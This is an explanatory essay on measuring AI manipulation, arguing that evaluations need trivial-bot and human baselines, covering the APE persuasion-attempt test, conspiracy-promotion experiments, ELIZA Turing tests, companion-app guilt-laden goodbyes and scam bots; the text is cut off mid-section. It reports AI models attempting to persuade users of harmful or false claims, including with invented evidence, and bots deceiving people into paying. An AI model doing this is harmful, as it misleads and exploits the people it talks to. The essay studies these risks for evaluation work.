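# Why AI manipulation evaluations need simple-bot and human baselines

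## What manipulation evaluations measure and what they compare against

A manipulation evaluation tests whether an AI model can change what people believe or do by getting around their judgment. It is a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, which developers and governments run, usually before a model's release, to find out whether it could cause severe harm. Typically, volunteers have a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to promote something, such as a policy or an investment. They state their opinion before and after, and sometimes get the chance to sign a petition or part with money. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts dozens of studies of AI influence with over 80,000 participants in two years.

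Suppose a chatbot in a manipulation evaluation urges 100 people to move their savings into a risky fund, and 30 do. That 30% success rate means little without a baseline, which is the result obtained without the model. If 28 out of 100 similar people choose the fund without the chatbot, the chatbot had almost no effect. If only 2 do, it had a large effect.

### Manipulation, persuasion and deception

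Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence, and leaves the person free to weigh them and say no. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a post for the AI developer Google DeepMind, illustrates the difference with an example about health advice, in which one model supplies facts that help someone decide well and another uses fear to push them into a decision that harms them. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the DeepMind study behind King's post, treats deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work through guilt or fear when every statement is true.

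These definitions are hard to apply to data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and how to separate it from legitimate influence. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, ties persuasion to reasons that people can inspect and reject, and adds that persuasion and manipulation are easy to conflate. Most experiments make the distinction harder to draw by asking people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which measures how far the belief moved but not what moved it. Akbulut and colleagues explain in a footnote that they call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" and avoid the word "manipulative" because participants may have responded to honest arguments as well as to manipulative ones.

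The size of a change in belief does not show whether people were misled or corrected. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. Each then talked with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed and was instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, a difference in size that could be due to chance. Almost all of the theories were false, so the first group had been misled and the second corrected, by similar amounts. Participants' opinions of the chatbot would not have revealed the difference either, because they rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the conspiracy.

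Checking the facts is of limited help. In that experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points. When Costello and colleagues ran a further experiment and told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the effect shrank by about two-thirds. The model could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context, a practice known as paltering. Many findings reported as manipulation are therefore, strictly, findings about influence of any kind.

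### Efficacy and propensity

Efficacy is how often an attempt changes what people believe or do. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. Measuring efficacy requires human participants, but propensity can be measured from transcripts alone, and the person in the transcript can be simulated.

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, counts attempts and ignores success. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, define an attempt as content whose apparent goal is to shape, reinforce or change someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. This is broader than manipulation, since an honest argument for a harmless opinion counts too. The test works as follows:

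1. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade a user of some statement. There are 600 statements in six categories, which range from harmless facts and opinions to conspiracy theories, the undermining of human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as torture.
2. A second model plays the user, who starts out firmly against the statement, at 20 or lower on a 100-point scale of belief.
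3. A third model judges whether each message from the model under test contains an attempt. A separate check picks out refusals.
4. The main result is the share of first replies that contain an attempt.

Three researchers labelled a sample of messages by hand to check the judge's accuracy. The judge matched their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on the plainly harmful topics. The sample left out refusals, which are easy to spot. The judge did badly when Kowal and colleagues had it grade the strength of attempts on a fine scale, so APE records only whether there was an attempt and counts clumsy and brilliant attempts the same.

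In the original tests, GPT-4o tried to persuade the simulated user of 59 out of 100 plainly harmful statements, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested later models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on these topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made them almost every time, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

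But the Gemini figure depends heavily on settings. It fell to 75% when the researchers cut two sentences from the prompt, including one telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. A higher reasoning setting lowered it from about 90% to about 25%. The propensity changes with the settings, but the test itself seems repeatable. In March 2026, a rerun on three older models for Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public implementation, produced results close to the originals. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which covers 13,590 scenarios in settings such as bargaining and sales, likewise reports no stable tendency to manipulate across contexts.

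Costello and colleagues later applied APE's judge to conversations with real people, which lets readers compare attempts with effects. They told four frontier models (the most capable models of the time) to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations with an attempt to promote the theory | Average change in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
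| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2's result mostly reflects its unwillingness to persuade. It argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of its conversations, so the −14.0 is very weak evidence of how persuasive it would be if it tried. An efficacy score that averages over refusals partly measures propensity. A high attempt rate doesn't determine the size of the effect either. The standard GPT-4o, in an earlier experiment with different participants, also tried in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Counting particular tactics has not been a better way to predict the effect so far. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), an analysis of 1,035 conversations between people and AI, reports that existing methods can detect manipulative tactics, but that the detected tactics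 do not track how far beliefs shift.

Counting attempts is still useful because researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into terrorism to see how many agree, and Kowal and colleagues argue that even a small success rate on such topics could do serious harm. But an attempt rate needs a different kind of baseline from a success rate. APE's simulated user has no real beliefs to change. The "baseline" setting in the Inspect Evals version gives the same model a neutral prompt, which shows how often it tries to persuade without being asked.

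### Five comparisons

For efficacy there are five baselines worth having, and each answers a different question.

1. No contact: how many people would have changed their minds or acted anyway?
2. Static text, meaning fixed material that argues for the same conclusion: does a conversation add anything to the arguments themselves?
3. A trivial bot, meaning a program that converses by fixed scripts or simple rules and has no real understanding of language: does the model's sophistication matter, or would any program that answers back do as well?
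4. A human who attempts the same influence under the same conditions: does the model do better than a person could?
5. An earlier AI model on the same test: has the new release changed anything?

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the next. Costello and colleagues left out a no-conversation group because earlier studies with the same method had found essentially no change in people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. That is a fair reason, and it addresses the first question, but not whether a well-written web page supporting the conspiracy would also have raised belief by 13.6 points. Akbulut and colleagues used information cards that participants flip over as a static-text baseline. Neither study included a trivial bot.

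The choice of baseline can also change the conclusion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares AI conversations with real campaign advertisements, and reports that older models only matched the advertisements, while models from late 2025 surpassed them. Someone who looked only at the older models would have concluded that chatbots are no more persuasive than ordinary campaigning.

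A human baseline also needs to specify which humans the model is compared with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, distinguishes the median person, the median professional and the best in the world, and a model can surpass one of these levels long before the next. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, included professional canvassers and champion debaters among the human persuaders, and the AI systems were still more persuasive. Many studies have no human comparison at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates seven experiments that it presents as representative, and four of them lack a human comparison, including the largest, with 76,977 participants.

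### Stating the difference

One common way to express the gap between a chatbot and a baseline is the percentage-point difference. Suppose 30 out of 100 people act after talking to the chatbot, and 20 out of 100 act after reading a leaflet. The model's uplift, meaning its improvement over the stated baseline, is 30 − 20 = 10 percentage points.

The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of people who acted divided by the number who didn't. The odds are 30/70, or about 0.43, for the chatbot and 20/80, or 0.25, for the leaflet. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. The number of people who acted is 50% higher with the chatbot (30 compared with 20), not 71% higher, as the odds ratio might suggest.

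An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the outcome is. If only 2% of leaflet readers had acted, the same ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 3.4% of the chatbot group acted, a gain of 1.4 percentage points instead of 10. Marginal risk, the expected harm a model adds to what would happen without it, depends on how many more people act, so a report that gives an odds ratio should also give the two underlying rates.

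Sample size matters too. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) for that odds ratio runs from about 0.9 to 3.3. This range includes 1, so the test could not rule out that the chatbot and the leaflet work equally well. With 1,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 2.1. Kowal and colleagues raised this problem in February 2026 about Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Google said it saw no evidence of greater manipulative efficacy than in earlier models, although the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error bars were too wide to show whether manipulative efficacy had increased, so the lack of evidence is weak grounds for reassurance.

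### The argument for baselines

The case for simple-bot and human baselines can be set out in five steps.

1. Crude means of influence, such as leaflets, scripted bots and ordinary people, already change what some people believe and do.
2. People differ in susceptibility, which is how readily a person yields to a given attempt at influence, whoever or whatever makes it.
3. A raw success rate therefore mixes the model's skill with the susceptibility of the people in the test.
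4. A test meant to detect new danger has to pick out what the model adds.
5. Such a test must therefore measure both: how often the model succeeds, and how often something cruder succeeds with the same kind of people.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical, so evidence could overturn them. On step 2, Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and estimated the gap in belief change between people who heard the case for a conspiracy and people who heard the case against it. The gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter, so the same chatbots would look more than twice as powerful if tested only on the second group.

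Step 3 follows from the first two, though in some settings it makes little difference. If almost nobody would take an action without the model, the raw rate and the uplift are nearly equal. Researchers have to show that this is true in their setting, and they can't do that with a no-contact group alone.

Step 4 is a claim about purpose, and critics could most reasonably reject this step. A person whom a chatbot talks out of their savings has lost the money whether or not a leaflet would have had the same effect, so anyone measuring a product's total harm should look at the raw rate. The argument also doesn't apply to propensity, which is how readily a model attempts manipulation. A model that tries to recruit someone for a terrorist group has failed a safety test, however often humans try to do the same.

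Step 1 is well supported for static text. One of the seven experiments in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* tested political propaganda on 8,221 people. Real covert propaganda written by humans had an effect of 23 percentage points, and the AI's text had an effect of 21.2, which would look alarming without the human comparison.

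## How people respond to very simple chatbots

The evidence on static text doesn't show how people respond to a crude program that can hold a conversation. The oldest and best-known example of such a program is ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. ELIZA matched patterns in typed sentences without understanding them, but some users treated it as if it did understand. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a simple program with understanding, feeling or humanity.

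Weizenbaum was interested in such illusions before he built ELIZA. His first paper, "How to make a computer appear intelligent" (1962), described a simple strategy for playing the board game gomoku. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024), the strategy interested him less than the "wonderful illusion of spontaneity" it created. Shrager argues that Weizenbaum then built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret machines, and never meant to invent a chatbot.

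### How ELIZA worked

ELIZA (Weizenbaum, 1966) was a program that typed replies to sentences a person entered on a typewriter connected to a shared computer. The replies came from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. Decomposition rules are patterns that split a sentence into numbered parts, and reassembly rules are templates that build a reply from those parts. The largest keyword dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 words.

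His paper traces what happens when someone types "You are very helpful":

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". It also swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first decomposition rule for "you", which looks for the phrase "I remind you of". The phrase isn't there, so the rule fails.
3. It tries another rule, which looks for "I are" with any words before and after. This one matches and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
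4. It applies the first reassembly rule on the list, which is "What makes you think I am" followed by part four. The reply is "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records that it has used this reassembly rule. The next sentence of the same form gets a reply that starts "Does it please you to believe I am".

The reply doesn't depend on what "very helpful" means. If the user had typed "You are a teapot", the program would have printed "What makes you think I am a teapot".

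Weizenbaum's program, ELIZA, ranks its keywords. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" takes priority over "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so the program can print "Who in particular are you thinking of". When a sentence contains no keyword, the program prints either a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or a reworked copy of an earlier sentence that contained "my". In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman types only "Bullies", and the program prints "Does that have anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you ...". It produced this question, which looks like a therapist's insight, just by storing and reworking a sentence she had typed near the start.

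Weizenbaum's best-known script, DOCTOR, was convincing largely because it imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly reflects a patient's words back. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking, not that he knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption and supplies the missing knowledge and insight. If the program had had to give advice about pensions, users would soon have noticed its lack of knowledge.

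### What Weizenbaum saw

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum writes only one sentence about how convincing ELIZA was, saying that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that it was not human. He doesn't report how many subjects there were, what they had been told, or how he tried to convince them. He suggests running a more rigorous experiment.

The more famous evidence comes from Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew what it was. She still asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to it. Weizenbaum told the story in 1967 and again in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, where he concluded that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

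This is an anecdote, and it doesn't clearly show a delusion. The secretary may have wanted privacy for the same reason people don't like others reading over their shoulder while they write in a diary. Grand Text Auto (2008) describes interviews by the sociologist Sherry Turkle in which some ELIZA users knowingly worked to keep the illusion going, and others tried to make the program talk as much nonsense as possible. Both groups had worked out roughly what the program did.

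The published conversation isn't a straightforward record either. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) compares it with versions in MIT's archives and finds that someone tidied it up before publication. In a version from March 1965, when asked whether coming here will help her, the woman says she could perhaps learn to get along with her father. In the 1966 version, she says at that point that she needs some help, and it is her mother she might learn to get along with. Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations, according to the project. Later writers often assumed that the woman was the secretary, but nobody has established who she was.

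An experiment from the same period suggests that people may not need even ELIZA's simple rules to find answers meaningful. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described students who asked a supposed counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students generally found them meaningful, and when an answer contradicted an earlier one, they looked for an interpretation that reconciled the two. Garfinkel had no comparison group with a real counsellor, so the experiment shows that people can find meaning in random answers but not how much better they would have found real advice.

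### Turing tests with ELIZA as a control

Controlled evidence came much later, when the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran versions of the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine.

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) randomly assigned 500 people recruited online to five groups. One group played the human partners and tried to come across as human. The other four groups were judges, who each talked for up to five minutes with a person, OpenAI's GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5, or a modern copy of ELIZA running the DOCTOR script. Judges decided their partner was human in 67% of conversations with people, 54% with GPT-4, 50% with GPT-3.5 and 22% with ELIZA.

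Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to measure the ELIZA effect, because a machine can pass a Turing test either by imitating people well or by meeting a gullible judge. They also needed to know that the test could detect a bad imitation. GPT-4's 54% pass rate was statistically indistinguishable from chance, and judges who weren't paying attention would have produced the same figure. But inattentive judges would also have scored ELIZA at about 50%, and the judges in this study did not.

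The human result matters as much as ELIZA's. Judges mistook a third of the real people for machines, so a perfect imitation of a person would have scored 67% in this test, not 100%. GPT-4 scored 13 percentage points below that and 32 points above ELIZA.

A judge who talks to only one partner can be generous or suspicious towards everybody, which moves all of these percentages up or down. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) removes this problem by having each judge talk to a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen. Judges knew that exactly one of the two was human and had to choose which. If they guessed at random, they would pick the machine 50% of the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and they played 1,023 usable games.

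Some of the AI models received only a minimal prompt, which gave some background information and told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human. Others also received the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

| Machine | Chosen as the human, overall | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
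| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Some of ELIZA's 23% probably came from judges who were guessing. If 46% of judges had no idea and guessed, while the rest always recognised ELIZA, half of the guesses would be wrong and ELIZA would score 23% without convincing anyone. It probably did convince some judges, since many who chose it gave reasons for their choice.

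Many judges thought ELIZA was human because it didn't behave like the AI they were used to. They called it sarcastic, and one wrote that an AI wouldn't "be so rude". ELIZA's DOCTOR script often answers a question with another question, which seems evasive to someone who expects a modern assistant's eagerness to help. Weizenbaum's users apparently credited the program with understanding, whereas some of these judges thought it was human because it was so uncooperative. ELIZA's score therefore depends partly on what people expect of AI at the time, and it could change again even if the program doesn't.

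In the 2024 test, judges took ELIZA for a human 22% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time. The judges who would fall for a surly machine may not be the ones who would fall for a fluent one, so the 22% can't be treated as part of the 54%. Subtracting 22 from 54 gives GPT-4's uplift over ELIZA for the group as a whole, but it doesn't identify which judges GPT-4 would fool and ELIZA wouldn't.

Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific participants and longer conversations, fixed at 15 minutes. Judges still chose OpenAI's GPT-5 over the real person in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%, both with the persona. They chose ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in 17% of games, compared with 27% among Prolific participants in the shorter test. With 95 and 73 games, a drop of that size could be due to chance.

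### What GPT-4o's score says about prompting

GPT-4o, given only the minimal prompt, did no better than ELIZA, although it is far more capable. In an earlier test with one partner per judge, GPT-4o with a persona passed as human 77% of the time. The two tests used different formats, so the difference in GPT-4o's results can't be attributed to the prompt alone. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa give a cleaner comparison because both took the three-party test with and without the persona. The persona raised GPT-4.5's score from 36% to 73% and LLaMa's from 38% to 56%.

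In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that would take. Someone had to tell them to display less knowledge and write more like a bored teenager. Jones and Bergen found the persona through an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so some human trial and error went into the 73% result.

A model that barely beats a trivial bot in a manipulation evaluation may be weak, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, and they can't tell which from the score alone. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 wasn't significantly better than ELIZA in either group of participants, so a developer who tested only that prompt could have reported that the model added little. The samples were small, with 60 to 76 games for each system in each group, so the test could easily have missed a difference of ten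 points.

### Flattery and politeness towards computers

Someone who mistakes a program for a person has a false belief, but hasn't necessarily changed their behaviour. Research on social responses to computers comes closer to studying such changes, and it began with machines even less conversational than ELIZA.

In *Silicon sycophants* (1997), B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass had 41 people work with a computer on a task. The computer gave some of them praise they believed reflected their performance, others praise they knew was unrelated to it, and the rest neutral feedback. People who knew the praise was unrelated to their performance still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than those who got neutral feedback. They responded much like the people who thought the praise was sincere.

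This result fits the definition of manipulation better than most evidence in this field. The participants had been told that the praise carried no information, so a change in how they rated their own work can't have come from weighing evidence. The stakes were trivial, though, and the outcome was a set of ratings rather than a decision to buy something or give something away.

*Talking body*, a study of how people perceive artificial agents, cites the flattery result as evidence for a theory called Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give off social cues, even when they know the rules don't apply. The theory's founding experiment, from 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Participants gave it an average rating of 5.6 when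 they answered the questionnaire on that same computer, as if to spare its feelings, and 4.5 when they answered on an identical computer next door. Each condition had only about ten participants.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. She argues that people respond socially to technology when it is new, and less so as they get used to it. In the early 1990s, hardly anyone had encountered a computer that displayed any social behaviour. She also cautions that today's participants may assume all computers are connected, and so may have been equally polite to both.

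Heyselaar tested politeness, not flattery, so Fogg and Nass's result still stands, but it rests on 41 people, and a related finding from the same research programme is now in doubt. Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* expects the theory to hold for them, because they are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. *One size fits all?* found that people treated robots less considerately than other people, and suggests that robots may no longer be new enough for the theory to apply. If the novelty explanation is right, experiments from the 1960s or 1990s with simple bots overestimate how strongly people would respond to the same bots today, so a developer who needs a simple-bot baseline has to measure a new one.

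### Scripted chatbots that change attitudes

Some scripted chatbots have changed opinions on contested subjects, mostly by giving people good information. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), Sacha Altay and colleagues tried to shift attitudes to genetically modified food. Users picked the objection that bothered them most from a menu, since they couldn't type freely, and the program displayed a rebuttal the researchers had written in advance.

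Altay and colleagues compared four groups. One read a neutral message, one read a short statement that scientists agree the food is safe, one used the chatbot, and one saw all of the chatbot's arguments at once on a page. The statement about scientific agreement made attitudes somewhat more positive. The chatbot and the full page of arguments both had a much larger effect, and the people who were most hostile at the start changed their attitudes the most. But the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the page.

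So a program that couldn't understand language changed people's minds on a subject many feel strongly about. It used accurate arguments that users were free to inspect and reject, which makes this rational persuasion rather than manipulation. Presenting the arguments in a conversation seems to have made them no more persuasive than the text alone.

*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines attitudes and intentions* (Altay and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar chatbot that the same research group built to answer common questions about COVID-19 vaccines. French participants who used it for a few minutes became more favourable to the vaccines and more willing to get vaccinated than participants who read a brief text. Here too the content was accurate. The chatbot offered far more information than the brief text, so the comparison can't separate the effect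 of the conversation from the effect of knowing more.

### A scripted request for money

A donation is a stricter test of persuasion than a changed answer on a questionnaire, because donating costs money. In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues* (2020), Weiyan Shi and colleagues had a largely scripted chatbot ask 790 people online to give to a charity. They randomly varied whether the chatbot was presented as a person or a bot, and what kinds of questions it asked before requesting a donation. People who believed they were talking to a person were more likely to donate.

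The researchers could assign a label, but participants decided for themselves whether to believe it. People who took the chatbot for a human may have been more trusting in general, and therefore more generous. The experiment also lacked a group that received a written appeal and a group that received no appeal, so we can't tell how many of the donations the chatbot caused.

How to classify the effect depends on how the bot was presented. An openly labelled bot that describes a real charity's work and asks for money does what a charity leaflet does. Some people surely gave out of politeness, because refusing felt rude, and street fundraisers rely on the same feeling. When a bot has a human name and someone gives partly because of that, the effect is deception, even if everything the bot says about the charity is true.

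### Companion apps and the one-line goodbye

The clearest case of manipulation comes from companion apps, which offer users a continuing relationship with an AI character. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 user farewells across six popular apps and found that more than a third received an emotionally loaded reply. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something interesting the user would miss, or described the character physically holding the user back.

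De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies against a neutral goodbye in experiments with a total of about 3,300 American adults. The most effective replies increased people's activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Like an odds ratio, this figure can make a small absolute difference look large. People normally do almost nothing further in the app after saying goodbye, so an increase of 14 times can amount to a few messages.

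The researchers traced the effect to curiosity and to anger at being pressured, not to greater enjoyment. Some participants also seem to have answered only out of politeness. Although politeness explains part of the effect, using guilt and manufactured curiosity is manipulation in the sense used here, because they get around a person's decision to leave without giving a reason to change it. The pushier messages also made people more likely to say that they felt manipulated and would stop using the app.

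ELIZA could have sent these messages, since they require only a fixed list of sentences and a rule that detects the word "bye". But the companion apps run on modern language models, and a guilt-laden goodbye presumably works better from a character that someone has talked to every evening for months. An experiment in which ELIZA held the conversation and then sent the same line would show how much the relationship contributes.

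### Whether low capability is enough

Simple programs can clearly affect some people. Prewritten arguments change attitudes, a single sentence delays people who want to leave a chat, and about a fifth of judges in a short test pick ELIZA as the human. These findings are enough to support the first step of the argument for baselines.

The Turing test results contradict the stronger claim that capability hardly matters. With a good prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 passed as human two to three times as often as ELIZA did, and three-quarters or more of the judges could identify ELIZA. The claim fits the persuasion results better, since Altay and colleagues' chatbot did so well with a menu of rebuttals, but the researchers had to know the common objections to genetically modified food and find good answers to them. A language model can produce such answers on any subject in seconds, and a comparison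 based on one carefully scripted topic doesn't measure that difference.

These experiments also didn't test whether a trivial bot can talk people into a harmful belief or a damaging mistake, which is the question that matters most for safety. The scripted bots that changed attitudes used accurate information, and those that manipulated people got only kind words or a few extra messages out of them. An ethics committee would be unlikely to allow a more harmful test, so the best evidence on whether crude bots can do serious harm comes from fraud.

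## How crude scam bots find victims

Scammers used crude programs on the public long before today's language models existed. They rarely publish results, so the evidence comes from regulators, security companies, victims and one research team that infiltrated a spam operation. Several of these sources show that a crude program reached many people or fooled somebody, but only the research team counted both attempts and successes.

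### CyberLover, the flirting bot

In December 2007, the Australian antivirus company PC Tools warned the public about CyberLover, a Russian program that could flirt automatically in chat rooms and on dating sites. PC Tools said in its announcement, which appeared as InformationWeek's *Beware of 'Flirting Robots'* (2007), that the program could lure people into revealing their identity or visiting malicious websites. The company also said that CyberLover could start relationships with up to ten partners in 30 minutes, and that its victims couldn't tell it from a human.

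PC Tools attributed the claims about the program's speed and realism to its creators, who were selling it. BetaNews' *Seductive Russian chat bot tries to steal your private data* (2007) gives the price as $24.95. The sellers boasted on their website that "not a single girl" had yet realised she was talking to a program, according to eWeek's *Russian Bot Stalks Chat-Room Women* (2007), a Reuters report. Fried (2007), on CNET, presented the figure of ten relationships in 30 minutes as PC Tools' own statement rather than the sellers' claim. The Washington State Attorney General's blog repeated the sellers' boasts as a warning to consumers.

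PC Tools' analyst also said the software could, among other things, fill in web forms and post messages, links and photos. An expert can check claims like these by examining the program, but measuring how many people it fools requires counting conversations with real people. The Reuters report mentions no such count and no identified victim. The sellers denied that the program was meant for fraud and said it would not go on sale until the following February, although Fried reported that PC Tools said it was already circulating in Russian chat forums.

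Both the sellers of CyberLover and PC Tools, which sold anti-malware software, had a commercial reason to make the bot sound convincing. The case shows that somebody expected people to buy a flirting bot in 2007, but it isn't evidence that the bot worked.

### Robert Epstein and "Ivana"

*From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how the psychologist Robert Epstein spent nearly four months exchanging romantic emails with what he concluded was a computer program. Epstein was better placed than most people to recognise a chatbot. He had directed the Loebner Prize competition, a yearly Turing test, in the early 1990s, and in 2007 he was editing a book on the same subject.

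He had found "Ivana" on a dating site. Her profile placed her in California, but she soon admitted that she lived in Russia. Her emails were affectionate, in poor English, and mostly about her mother and her friends. After two months he began to worry, because she never phoned and ignored his specific remarks, including one about Vladimir Putin. In January she described a walk in the park on a day when, according to a weather website, it was −11°C and snowing heavily. She ignored his question about that too. Finally he sent her a line of random letters, and she replied with another long email about her mother.

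The random letters showed that nobody was reading Epstein's emails carefully, but not that Ivana was a program. A person sending the same prepared messages to dozens of men could have replied the same way. Epstein had firmer evidence in a second case. He told Radiolab's *Clever Bots* (2011) that a programmer in the UK had contacted him to say another woman he was writing to was a chatbot.

Epstein thinks he was fooled partly because he wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, and partly because her poor English lowered his expectations. He also had no particular reason to look for a machine, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges knew they might be talking to one, and most of them recognised ELIZA within five minutes. Turing tests may therefore underestimate how long a crude program can go undetected on a dating site.

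But Epstein's story is about one man, who reports no financial loss. Nobody knows how many other people received Ivana's letters and deleted them, so we can't calculate a success rate from his case.

### Ashley Madison's fake women

Ashley Madison, a dating website for people seeking affairs, is better documented. In December 2016, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the site's operators. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) alleges that the site had 28,417 fake profiles in 2014, all but three of them female, and that staff had built them from the photographs and details of members inactive for at least a year.

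The fake profiles sent "winks", automated replies and stock messages to members who had no credits. These members could receive messages for free, but a man who wanted to answer even a stock greeting had to pay first. The software could therefore make money without keeping up a convincing conversation.

JDI Dating, a company with 18 dating websites, used the same method. According to the FTC (2014), new users immediately began receiving messages that seemed to come from interested people nearby but almost always came from computer-generated profiles. Users had to buy a membership, at $10 to $30 a month, before they could reply. The company agreed to pay $616,165 in redress.

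These cases offer evidence of real harm, which the laboratory studies couldn't. If the FTC is right, trivial bots deceived people into paying modest sums for contact with women who didn't exist.

The FTC's documents don't show how often the trick worked. The Ashley Madison complaint states that the fake profiles led people to pay "in many instances", and the JDI announcement refers to "many users". IBTimes UK's *Ashley Madison parent company Avid Life Media facing 'fembot' investigation* cites a Gizmodo analysis, which found that 20 million of Ashley Madison's 31 million men had received a message from a bot. That figure doesn't show how many of them paid as a result.

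The complaint's other figures don't show how often the bots succeeded. Over 1.4 million American consumers had paid for Ashley Madison's services by the end of 2015, equal to about 7% of the roughly 19 million profiles Americans had created since 2002, but some of them would have paid anyway to write to real members. The site earned an estimated $47.4 million in the US in 2015, although the fake profiles had ended in August 2014, according to the complaint. Some of that money may have come from men whom the bots had drawn in earlier, but the site clearly had other ways to attract paying customers. To isolate the bots' effect, the company would have had to withhold the fake messages from a random group of men and count how many paid.

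The settlement doesn't help measure the effect either. The FTC (2016) announced that the operators would pay about $1.6 million to federal and state authorities, but the case also covered a data breach that exposed the details of 36 million users. The allegations never went to trial because the operators settled.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured a success rate for spam sent by Storm, a network of hijacked computers. Security researchers call each hijacked computer a "bot", although it can't hold a conversation. Spam is therefore closer to a static-text baseline than to a trivial bot.

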